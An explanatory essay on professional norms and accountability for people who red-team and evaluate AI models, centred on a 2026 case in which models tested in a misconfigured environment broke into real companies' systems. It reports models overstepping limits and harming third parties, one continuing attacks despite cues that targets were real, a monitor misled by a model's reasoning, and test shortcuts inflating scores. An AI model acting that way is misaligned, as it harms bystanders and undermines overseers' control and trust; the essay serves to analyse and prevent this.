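# Professional norms for staff and contractors who do safety work on AI systems

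## Who does safety work on AI systems, and who employs them?

Safety work on AI systems here means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, before and after release. Developers (the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) do part of this testing with their own staff and rely on outsiders for the rest. Some testers are salaried researchers who spend months on an unreleased model. Others are freelancers who work to a deadline with only a chat window and a form. No settled code of conduct covers all of these people. The field is young, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, wrote that few outside organisations can do such assessments rigorously and securely. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, treat the labour behind the tests as part of the problem,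 alongside the technique. Any rule of conduct for testers has to start from their terms of work, because these determine what testers can look for and whom they can tell about their findings.

### Evaluation and red-teaming

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. The evaluator fixes the task, the scoring and the conditions so that someone else can run the same test on the next model. For example, OpenAI published a harmless test of persuasion called MakeMeSay, in which one AI system tries to trick another into saying a secret word.

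Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the weakness. Testers of the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) cite this as an example of a newly discovered risk in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI then built an automated evaluation that detects when the model strays from its preset voices.

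Both kinds of work require a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A reviewer who was careless or under pressure could have let the first estimate stand.

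### Five working positions

A developer's own staff do the core of the testing. In the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, internal teams check whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities and, if so, whether its protections are good enough. The developer pays and manages these teams. They report their results to the colleagues who decide whether to release the model, and the public learns what the company chooses to publish in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Their work normally continues from one model to the next.

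Specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, employ safety workers and may serve several rival developers. A single mistake can therefore affect more than one developer. In 2026 a misconfigured test environment at Irregular led to incidents with models from OpenAI and other developers (OpenAI, 2026). Evaluators' funding varies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and some decline it. The compensation never depends on the result. METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is funded by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

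Specialists take their instructions mainly from their own managers. OpenAI describes their evaluations as open-ended work, with outside teams applying their own methods to an agreed area of risk. It controls the results more tightly, reviewing and approving what assessors publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Assessors also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. The contract excerpts OpenAI has released treat both the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An engagement usually centres on one launch but can begin well before it. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

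Experts whom a developer hires directly for one project have closer ties to it than a specialist firm does, because there is no employer between them. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, whose 2023 application round closed on 1 December. OpenAI chose which members to call on and paid them for each project. Members could commit to as few as five to ten hours a year. They could be bound to secrecy indefinitely, though they remained free to publish their other research. OpenAI received the findings and has published many of them in system cards and blog posts.

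Workers supplied by an outsourcing firm or an online platform have the least direct tie to the developer. According to SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, an outsourcing firm may employ the worker, while a platform treats the worker as an independent contractor and pays by the task, and only if the client approves the work. The CWA, an American trade union, found in a study of 160 survey responses and 15 interviews that "complex webs of contractors" employ data workers in the United States too. Instructions and results both pass through the intermediary, and the engagement may last for a project or a single task.

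Outsourced safety projects can be large. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which relays a WIRED investigation, describes a recent project in which the firm Covalen managed hundreds of contractors for Meta. They opened accounts as under-18s, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. The companies behind those chatbots did not know. Meta called the project routine safety work. Some outsourced workers have specialist training. Fortune (2025) reported that the supplier Scale AI had taken on contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, and that OpenAI was turning to Mercor, a firm that finds experts for AI companies.

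Governments also employ people to do safety work. The best-known government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They depend on developers for early access but set up their own tests. For example, AISI builds simulated computer networks and decides which targets are in bounds. Their work can continue after launch. OpenAI gave a CAISI team early access to its ChatGPT Agent product, and the team later red-teamed the released version. Results go to the institute and the developer, and some are made public. AISI has circulated a Canadian institute's argument for being open about aims and methods, except for details that would help someone misuse a model.

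Public money also pays for work at METR, a private nonprofit that receives some of its funding from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

### How developers describe their use of outsiders

The fullest account by a developer of using outside red-teamers is OpenAI's 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues. OpenAI has used them for its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for this practice, which are to discover new risks, to attack existing protections, to bring in knowledge that the staff lack, and to get a view from people with less of a stake in the answer. Because internal staff have seen the early results, they decide what to test first and then choose red-teamers with matching expertise. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while misinformation and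 bias weighed more for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked on GPT-4o with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages.

OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers see, which limits what they can conclude. Testers can use a version without safeguards to learn what the model is capable of, but they learn little about the product people will use. If they test a released version, they can examine the product with all its safeguards, but too late to prevent the first harm. OpenAI then gives testers instructions, which are open-ended for exploration and narrower when it already has a particular threat in mind. Testers usually record each finding in a set format with the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reason for the rating.

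OpenAI's staff, not the testers, then decide whether a finding breaks an existing policy, calls for a new one or needs no change. Ahmad and colleagues concede that outsiders and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and they want outside bodies to set risk thresholds and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks that testers discover. They also note that early access can give a red-teamer an unfair advantage in research or business. This is the company's own description of its practice in 2024, and it includes no figures on how often a finding led to a change.

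In a later case, outside assessors could see more clearly what became of their advice. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked them to review its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with the models. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, which covers several developers, describes three ways the Forum's members use outside assessors: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In robustness work, they apply their own methods to the same safety claims. In supplementation, they add expertise or extra hands to the internal team, for example when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test. The difference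 matters for conduct because someone who confirms a safety claim has to be free to reject it, whereas someone who supplements the team is in effect temporary staff. The same person could do both for the same developer within a year.

The Forum says its members have "used or considered" these approaches, so the report is weak evidence of how common any of them is. The Forum also treats outsiders as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement, and says they should get only the minimum information that the task needs.

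### What red-teamers told interviewers

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through the participants' own contacts. The first two interviews were trials, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. The group included company staff, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert in risk management. More than half had less than a year's experience. Two researchers first coded the transcripts independently, then resolved their differences through discussion.

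Only two of the 17 worked for outsourcing firms. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the system's defenders) win, to save trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. The other had tested weather-forecasting software. His team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. Managers were at first amused by the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. When the tests exposed a flaw in the architecture that the defenders could not repair, leaders ordered the team to stop.

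Timing explains part of this. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding means expensive rework. Being employed by the developer did not prevent problems either. A red-teamer at a social media company checked only for words on a list that others had given him, and an engineer at an e-commerce company said the aim was to be the second least compliant firm in the industry, so that regulators would look elsewhere.

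The interviews show that a client can weaken a test without falsifying anything, by narrowing its scope or ending it early, and that the red-teamer's own manager may relay the client's instruction. Two outsourced workers in one country are too few to show how often clients suppress findings, and Ren and colleagues report only the participants' side.

### An invented assignment

The client and the tester are further removed from each other when the work passes through a subcontracting chain, a series of contracts linking the developer to the person who does the work. Suppose a developer is about to release a cooking assistant. An earlier version tended to forget users' food allergies in long conversations, and the safety team wants 5,000 test conversations in Portuguese within two weeks.

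| Link in the chain | What it hands down | What can drop out here | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A six-page brief | Earlier test results, which it treats as secret | Payment on delivery |
| Outsourcing firm | A two-page task sheet | The developer's name, the reason for the worry, the number to ring in an emergency | 5,000 rated conversations |
| Platform | A form with a five-point scale | The request for long conversations, since the platform pays for ten minutes a task | Complete forms in the right format |
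| Freelancer | Nothing further | Anything for which the form has no field | A rating for each conversation |

One freelancer, a trained dietitian, continues a conversation until the assistant suggests an almond cake to a user who mentioned a nut allergy twenty messages earlier. This is exactly the fault the developer feared. The form asks her to rate the last answer, so she gives it the lowest mark and explains why in the comments box. The platform checks that she has filled in every field. The outsourcing firm averages the marks and leaves out the comments, which its contract does not mention. The developer reads that 96 per cent of the answers were acceptable and releases the product.

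Everyone in this story has kept their contract, but nobody had agreed to pass an unexpected finding to someone who could act on it. The dietitian cannot do so herself because she does not know who the developer is. The developer can point out that it commissioned a test and saw a good result.

### Clients, the public and fellow workers

A tester may have duties to three groups: clients, the public and fellow workers. Clients can expect competent work, discretion and an honest account of the results, although it is unclear whether the dietitian's client is the platform that pays her or the developer that needs her finding. The public has no contract with the tester and doesn't pay for the work, but its safety is the reason for the test. Fellow workers include the colleague who inherits a badly documented test, the junior who takes the blame for an unwelcome result, and anyone who shares the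 strain of reading harmful material. In the weather-forecasting case, the leaders wanted the attacks to end, people who rely on forecasts needed the flaw fixed, and the rest of the red team had to keep working for managers who were already furious.

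## Who answers when the work passes through several firms?

In the cooking-assistant example, a warning was lost as it passed between firms. In the best-documented real failure, from 2026, a mistake at one testing firm affected four of its clients and organisations that had no part in the tests. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran hacking tests on machines that were unintentionally connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used that connection to break into real computer systems. Irregular and its clients have not published their contracts, so outsiders cannot tell which firm had agreed to check the connection, but the firms' own accounts show who could have prevented, noticed or reported the intrusions.

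### The Irregular case in order

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator invents a company, builds computers for it and hides secret information (the flag) on one of them. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers switch off the filters that block hacking requests in the public product, which is safe only if the model cannot reach anything real. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and wrote that neither firm had known of the fault until late July.

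Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* details one scenario, in which its engineers tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. They gave the company a made-up name. Irregular normally checks such names against existing companies and websites, but this time the check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside Irregular's own network. In most runs the model stayed within that network, but in a handful it went to the real site and attacked it.

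Anthropic's first review found intrusions at three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the model used one of them to get into the infrastructure of a security company it had not set out to attack. In a third scenario, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

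On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a separate accident, in which its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three intrusions on Friday. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. By the end of the month it had reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

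Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Anthropic went public the next day, and OpenAI followed on 4 August. OpenAI reported that its model had broken into the real site behind a fictional name and had found and used credentials to operate it. Meta confirmed an incident the same week. According to The Indian Express, Meta said only that its models had breached another organisation in a similar manner and that it would give a full account later.

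Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular would not tell a reporter whether any other client had had the same problem. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular then acknowledged that all four developers' disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

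Anthropic's first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. The total was now four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic also reported that, in the case of the company with the matching name, Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

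### How rare were the intrusions?

Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". The two rates are not comparable. Anthropic counted runs, and its total covers all the cyber evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Irregular counted incidents, did not publish their number or the total number of simulations, and did not define an advanced simulation. The seventh run cannot be added to the six in Anthropic's rate because it came from transcripts outside the 141,006.

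Both figures also average over many tests that were unlikely to go wrong in this way. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from one evaluation, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many times it ran that evaluation. If it ran it 400 times, the rate for that evaluation was one in a hundred.

A low rate of intrusions is less reassuring when there are many runs. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the top of Irregular's range, and the runs were independent, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one intrusion.

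Time was also short. Irregular says its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, although The Indian Express describes tests that last days or weeks and reports that the firm has about 45 staff. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The longest could therefore take up most of a 48-hour engagement, leaving little time to read the transcript before the results were due. None of the firms has disclosed who set the deadlines.

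### Where the accounts differ

Irregular writes that every disclosure concerns one underlying issue, which originated from a single evaluation scenario. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. All three involved the open connection, but the matching name explains only one. "One issue" fairly describes the cause but understates the consequences, since a company whose records a model deleted needs an explanation whether or not the same fault affected anyone else. The number of victims is also uncertain, because models from several developers attacked the site behind the fictional name and the developers' lists may overlap.

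Warnings went both ways. According to the headline of Constantin's article, Irregular told four developers in late July, but Anthropic says it told Irregular. By that account, a client checking its own records for unintended internet access after OpenAI's disclosure found a fault that the firm running the tests had missed.

The firms also disagree about how much the models contributed. In July Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude kept describing its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. Constantin similarly argues that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of supplier management, and that the issue would be capability if four developers had lost control of four models.

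Anthropic's later experiments weaken that reading. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a replica of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

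Irregular maintains that the case of the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic's evidence deserves more weight because it is detailed and goes against the company's first account. It still comes from a developer testing its own models, and Anthropic cautions that results from a replica may not hold in the real world. If the models' behaviour was part of the cause, a developer cannot put all the responsibility on the firm that left the connection open. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter.

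Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has shifted his emphasis as well. In August he told reporters that his firm had made an error and that the models had compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. In November he blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said Irregular's staff had not set up the "isolation guards" as intended and the models had not subverted any safeguards. He called the fix straightforward and said it was made "during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, since the earliest known intrusion had happened six months before. Time pressure helps explain how a skilled team could make an elementary mistake, but it is still unclear whether the client or the firm should have allowed more time.

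An outside investigation may answer some of these questions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and employees, for eight weeks at first. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes for such inquiries to examine transcripts, interview staff and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. The terms Anthropic has described do not mention Irregular's configuration records or contracts, where evidence about the "misunderstanding" would be.

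METR has since published two other pieces on Anthropic, but neither gives the results of this investigation. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. A METR report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation into the hacking. For now, almost everything known about the case comes from the firms involved.

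### Who could have checked, watched, stopped and warned?

Irregular built the environment, so it was best placed to check that the machines were cut off from the internet. An engineer could have tried to reach an outside address from each machine and refused to start if the attempt succeeded. But the developers were supplying models without their usual safeguards, and they could have asked for proof of that check or repeated it themselves. Anthropic concedes that it would have helped if either side had carefully validated every route to the internet.

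The problem could also have been caught in the instructions to the model. Irregular stresses that the model received the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic points out that none of the prompts limited where Claude could look. Both can be true, because a model can be given a target's addresses without being told to stay within them. The addresses and any such limits belong in the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what a test may attack. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping. These promises suggest that the earlier arrangements were unclear, although neither firm has published those arrangements.

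Irregular considered monitoring the tests harder. Ordinary security software raises an alarm when it detects an attack, and these runs consisted of attacks. The intrusions usually came after hundreds of steps. This explains well why staff could not easily judge the model's behaviour, but it is a weaker excuse in a test without internet access, where any outside traffic is a fault whatever the model is trying to do, so a monitor need only detect the connection.

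In a separate case, the UK's AISI had a harder task because it had deliberately given models internet access to fetch tools. It began the evaluation on 25 July, detected unusual data transfers through its security monitoring on 28 July, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular and Anthropic, by contrast, missed one intrusion for seven months.

The developers also had records to watch. Anthropic held transcripts of its runs but searched them for this problem only after the Hugging Face disclosure. Transcripts can mislead a reviewer because they include the model's own account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tried a new type of monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. Network logs do not depend on the model's reasoning, so someone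 should read them as well as the transcripts.

Either firm could have stopped a test, but only if somebody knew it had gone wrong. Once Anthropic was looking, it responded well, halting all its cyber evaluations on the day it first found suspicious transcripts, before it had confirmed an intrusion. In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, so even the model had no working way to end the test.

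Several firms could each have left it to another to tell the victims. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations itself, three days after identifying them, and reported in September that it had notified all affected parties. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties had received notice but did not name the sender. Irregular wrote that it had "ensured" that affected parties were told. This is unsatisfactory for the owner of the site with the unlucky name, because models from several companies may have broken in, and the owner could hear from all of those companies, or from none if each assumed that another had written.

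Only Irregular knew who its other clients were, so it had to be the one to warn them. It told OpenAI two days after Anthropic's notice, which was quick. A firm outside the case could also act on the public news. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Blameless review and accountability

Anthropic described its approach as "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". A blameless postmortem is a review of what went wrong in which the people involved can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. Investigators learn more from staff who are not defending themselves. The method suits a case like this one, in which an engineer overlooked a domain name, someone left a connection open, a prompt set no limits and nobody was reading the logs. Any one of these would have done little harm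 alone, and sacking the engineer who chose the domain name would not have fixed the other problems.

Accountability establishes beforehand who must do a task, lets someone check that they have done it, and settles what they owe if they have not. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a generous commitment to make repairs at its own end, but it leaves open whether Anthropic or Irregular will pay to restore a company's deleted records.

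Civil aviation separates accident investigation from liability. Under international rules, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators can therefore treat a pilot's error as a symptom of poor training or design. Injured passengers can still claim compensation from the airline under a separate treaty. AI developers and evaluators could likewise protect individual staff who report mistakes honestly while keeping the firms answerable for the results.

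So far the second half is missing. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not respond when Martin asked whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. The Israeli business daily Globes reported, in *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, that the law does not oblige companies to tell a regulator about faults in test environments, though it did not name a jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular, which also received more enquiries from potential customers and more job applications. Few firms can do this kind of testing, so a client that is unhappy with one of them has few alternatives.

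Unclear responsibility also made it harder to find the causes. According to Globes, each developer investigated its own part, and lawyers for all sides had to work out whether Irregular could legally share transcripts. Irregular now wants firms to agree on transcript sharing before a test begins. Engineers could then start comparing evidence on the day of an incident.

### Clinical trials

Drug companies faced the same problem long ago. The sponsor, the company that starts a clinical trial, often pays contract firms to monitor hospitals, run laboratories and manage data. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry associations, published the current international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), in 2025. National rules give it legal effect.

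Under the guideline, a sponsor may transfer any of its tasks to a service provider but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. The sponsor must choose a suitable provider, put the transfer in writing and oversee the important work, including anything the provider subcontracts. The sponsor keeps every task that the agreement does not specifically transfer. The provider must manage the quality of its own work and report incidents that could affect participants or results.

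If the developer is treated as the sponsor and Irregular as the provider, the rule about untransferred tasks means that at least one of them was responsible for sealing the machines, despite the "misunderstanding". If the contract clearly gave Irregular that job, Irregular failed to do it and the developer failed to oversee it. If the contract was unclear, the job stayed with the developer. American drug regulations go further by subjecting a contract firm that takes on a sponsor's obligation to the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails to comply.

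The comparison does not hold for the people at risk. Trial participants have given consent, an ethics committee has approved the plan, and doctors know whom to call if a drug proves harmful. The owner of the site with the matching name had not agreed to anything, and no one knew that the site was at risk. The guideline also sets out duties between one sponsor and its providers, so it gives little guidance when a provider's fault affects four rival sponsors at once, which is the most unusual feature of the Irregular case.

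A sponsor is entitled to supervise a laboratory closely, but an outside evaluator loses much of its value if the developer supervises its judgement. A developer could cite "oversight" to justify interfering with an unwelcome test. The sensible limit is to let the developer inspect the containment (the network, the credentials and the emergency stop) and to leave the scoring and conclusions to the evaluator.

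### Group audits

Auditing is a closer parallel for work that ends in a published judgement. A large company may have subsidiaries in thirty countries, each with local auditors, but one lead firm, the group auditor, signs the opinion on the combined accounts. The international standard for this work is ISA 600 (Revised), which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023.

The partner in charge of a group audit remains responsible for its quality, however much of the work other firms do. Before the work starts, the partner must establish that the local auditors are competent, independent and have enough time. The group auditor then directs and supervises them, reviews their work in more depth where the risk is higher, and decides whether their findings are adequate. Local auditors must report specified matters to the group auditor, such as signs of fraud. The published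 audit report normally does not mention the local auditors. Where the law requires it to, the report must also state that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility.

In Irregular's case, the requirement about time is the most useful. A developer that accepted a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for a complex test would have had to ask whether this left enough time to check the machines and read the transcripts, and could not have treated time pressure as purely its supplier's problem. It would also have had to look more closely at the riskiest work, such as running a model without safeguards on a network full of attack targets.

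But a developer that directs tests of its own model is a poor fit for the role of group auditor. Auditors have to be independent of the company they examine, and the developer is closer to being that company. The standard fits better where an independent evaluator takes on the whole assessment and hires other firms for parts of it. That evaluator could then sign for all the work, including work by freelancers further down the chain.

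Under American audit rules, a lead auditor may instead divide responsibility with another firm and disclose in its report how much of the company that firm audited. Developers could do something similar by naming in their system cards who tested what, which would help readers judge the results. It would be less useful to a hacked company, because responsibility for an open connection, a missing limit in the prompt and an unread log is hard to divide between firms.

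A clear rule also does not guarantee good supervision. Although a named person was already responsible for the group audit, audit inspectors reported that group auditors were too little involved in other firms' work. Standard-setters revised ISA 600 partly for this reason.

### Notified bodies in the EU

Article 33 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for when certain AI assessors hand part of their work to a subcontractor or subsidiary. It applies to notified bodies rather than the assessors discussed here. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check whether products comply with the law, and some high-risk AI systems need approval from one.

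The notified body must make sure that the subcontractor meets the same requirements it does, including independence, confidentiality and competence, and must inform its supervising authority. It may subcontract only if the AI system's provider agrees, and it is fully responsible for the subcontractor's tasks. For five years after the subcontracting ends, it must keep documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority. Article 31 also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability, and to employ people who can evaluate work done by outsiders.

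If a notified body had hired Irregular, most of the uncertainty would have gone away. The body would have been responsible for the open connection even if Irregular alone had caused it, and the developer would have known which firm was doing the test. The duty to keep records would also have mattered, since Anthropic could find the January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcripts.

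The developers in the actual case engaged Irregular directly, without a notified body. The Act covers general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini under separate rules that do not require approval from one. So no one broke Article 33, but it is still a good example to follow here. The Article also covers only the quality of assessments. A body that takes full responsibility for a subcontractor's work has clear obligations to its supervising authority, but the Article gives no procedure for telling or compensating an outsider harmed by a test.

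### A division of duties

The rules in all three fields leave the party at the top of the chain responsible for work it hands down. For tests like Irregular's, that would make the developer responsible. The developer decides to run the model without safeguards, uses the results, and usually has far more money than a firm of 45 people. A victim is also more likely to be able to identify the developer than its supplier.

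Evaluators might grow careless if their clients carried the cost of harm. A contract can address this by letting the developer, after paying the victim, recover money from an evaluator that broke its promises. Developers who carry the risk might also avoid outside testing or insist on controlling it. This is a serious worry in a field with so few capable firms, and a reason to limit the developer's control to containment. Making Irregular liable for everything would be worse, since a single large claim could close a firm on which several developers depend.

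The evaluator still has to take on two duties. Only Irregular could see that the same fault affected several clients, so it has to warn them. For the same reason, it should coordinate notices when models from several developers have broken into the same organisation.

The table applies this reasoning to the Irregular case. "The developer" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google, each for its own model. The allocation is a proposal, and no publicly known law or contract currently imposes it on these firms.

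| Duty | Who should answer | What happened in 2026 | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in writing whether the test may use the internet, and what is off limits | The developer, with Irregular's written agreement | Anthropic reported a "misunderstanding"; its prompts set no limits on where to look | ICH E6(R3): tasks not transferred in writing stay with the sponsor |
| Seal the machines, check invented names and test the isolation before each batch | Irregular | The connection was open and the name check missed a real domain | ICH E6(R3): the provider manages the quality of its own work |
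| Obtain proof of isolation before supplying a model without safeguards | The developer | Anthropic conceded that both sides could have checked more carefully | ICH E6(R3) and ISA 600: oversight of delegated work |
| Allow enough time for checks and review | The developer | Typical turnaround was 48 to 72 hours | ISA 600: other auditors must have sufficient time |
| Watch network traffic and stop the test at any unplanned connection | Irregular | Neither firm noticed until July, although one intrusion dated from January | None of the three; AISI's monitoring is a working example |
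| Read transcripts and stop the test if the model leaves its limits | The developer | Anthropic searched for the problem after the Hugging Face disclosure | ISA 600: review in proportion to risk |
| Tell the affected organisation | The developer; Irregular coordinates if several developers' models broke in | Anthropic gave notice itself; OpenAI did not name who had done so | None of the three covers strangers to the test |
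| Warn other clients with the same environment | Irregular | It told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic | None of the three |
| Compensate the affected organisation | The developer, which may then recover money from Irregular | No firm has announced any compensation | AI Act, Article 31: compulsory liability insurance |
| Publish the causes | Irregular for the shared fault, the developer for its model's behaviour | Four developers made separate disclosures over seven weeks | None of the three |

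## What do existing codes of conduct ask, and do codes change behaviour?

The duties in the Irregular case fall on firms, but the people who do the testing may also have promised to follow a professional code. The codes closest to their work cover computing in general, penetration testing (breaking into a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses) and AI auditing. Each is a private code that the body that issues it can enforce only against people who have joined or who work under its name.

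### Who has agreed to what

The broadest code is the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. It is meant for everyone in computing, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way" (ACM, 2018). But only ACM members have to commit to it, and a virologist hired to red-team a developer's model has probably never joined.

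CREST is a membership body that accredits security-testing firms and certifies individual testers. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) for consultants covers anyone who helps to deliver an accredited service, from the first discussion of scope to the final sign-off. This includes subcontractors, so the code can apply to a freelancer who belongs to no professional body. It applies only if the member firm holds CREST accreditation for the service and its contract with the client mentions CREST. The services listed include penetration testing and vulnerability assessment but not AI red-teaming, though the list is open-ended. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) for member companies requires each firm to make its staff, contractors and partners aware of its policies.

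Britain also has a register of security practitioners, which the UK Cyber Security Council maintains. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Professional Standards*, everyone on the register signs an ethical declaration. The Engineering Council's *Guiding Ethical Principles for Cyber Security Professionals* include making no false or unjustified statements, dealing with known conflicts of interest and reporting unintended ones. The UK Cyber Security Council (2023) gives guidance on discipline but leaves its licensed bodies to apply that guidance.

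ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems and trains people to apply them, holds the auditors it certifies to a code of ethics. In September 2025 the British government announced a plan to bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and reporting on whether they can be trusted. That code would still need a body willing to enforce it. Codes for auditors also suit checking a system against fixed criteria better than they suit red-teaming, which often looks for faults that nobody has yet written a criterion for.

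The ACM and CREST codes overlap a good deal, as the table shows.

| | ACM members | Consultants on CREST assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Tell the employer or client if you lack the necessary expertise | Seek advice from qualified colleagues, make no misleading claims about your expertise, and answer for the people you supervise |
| Public interest | Treat the public good as paramount, and report signs of risks that might cause harm | Challenge illegal or unethical requests in writing, and try to dissuade your firm from continuing an unlawful act |
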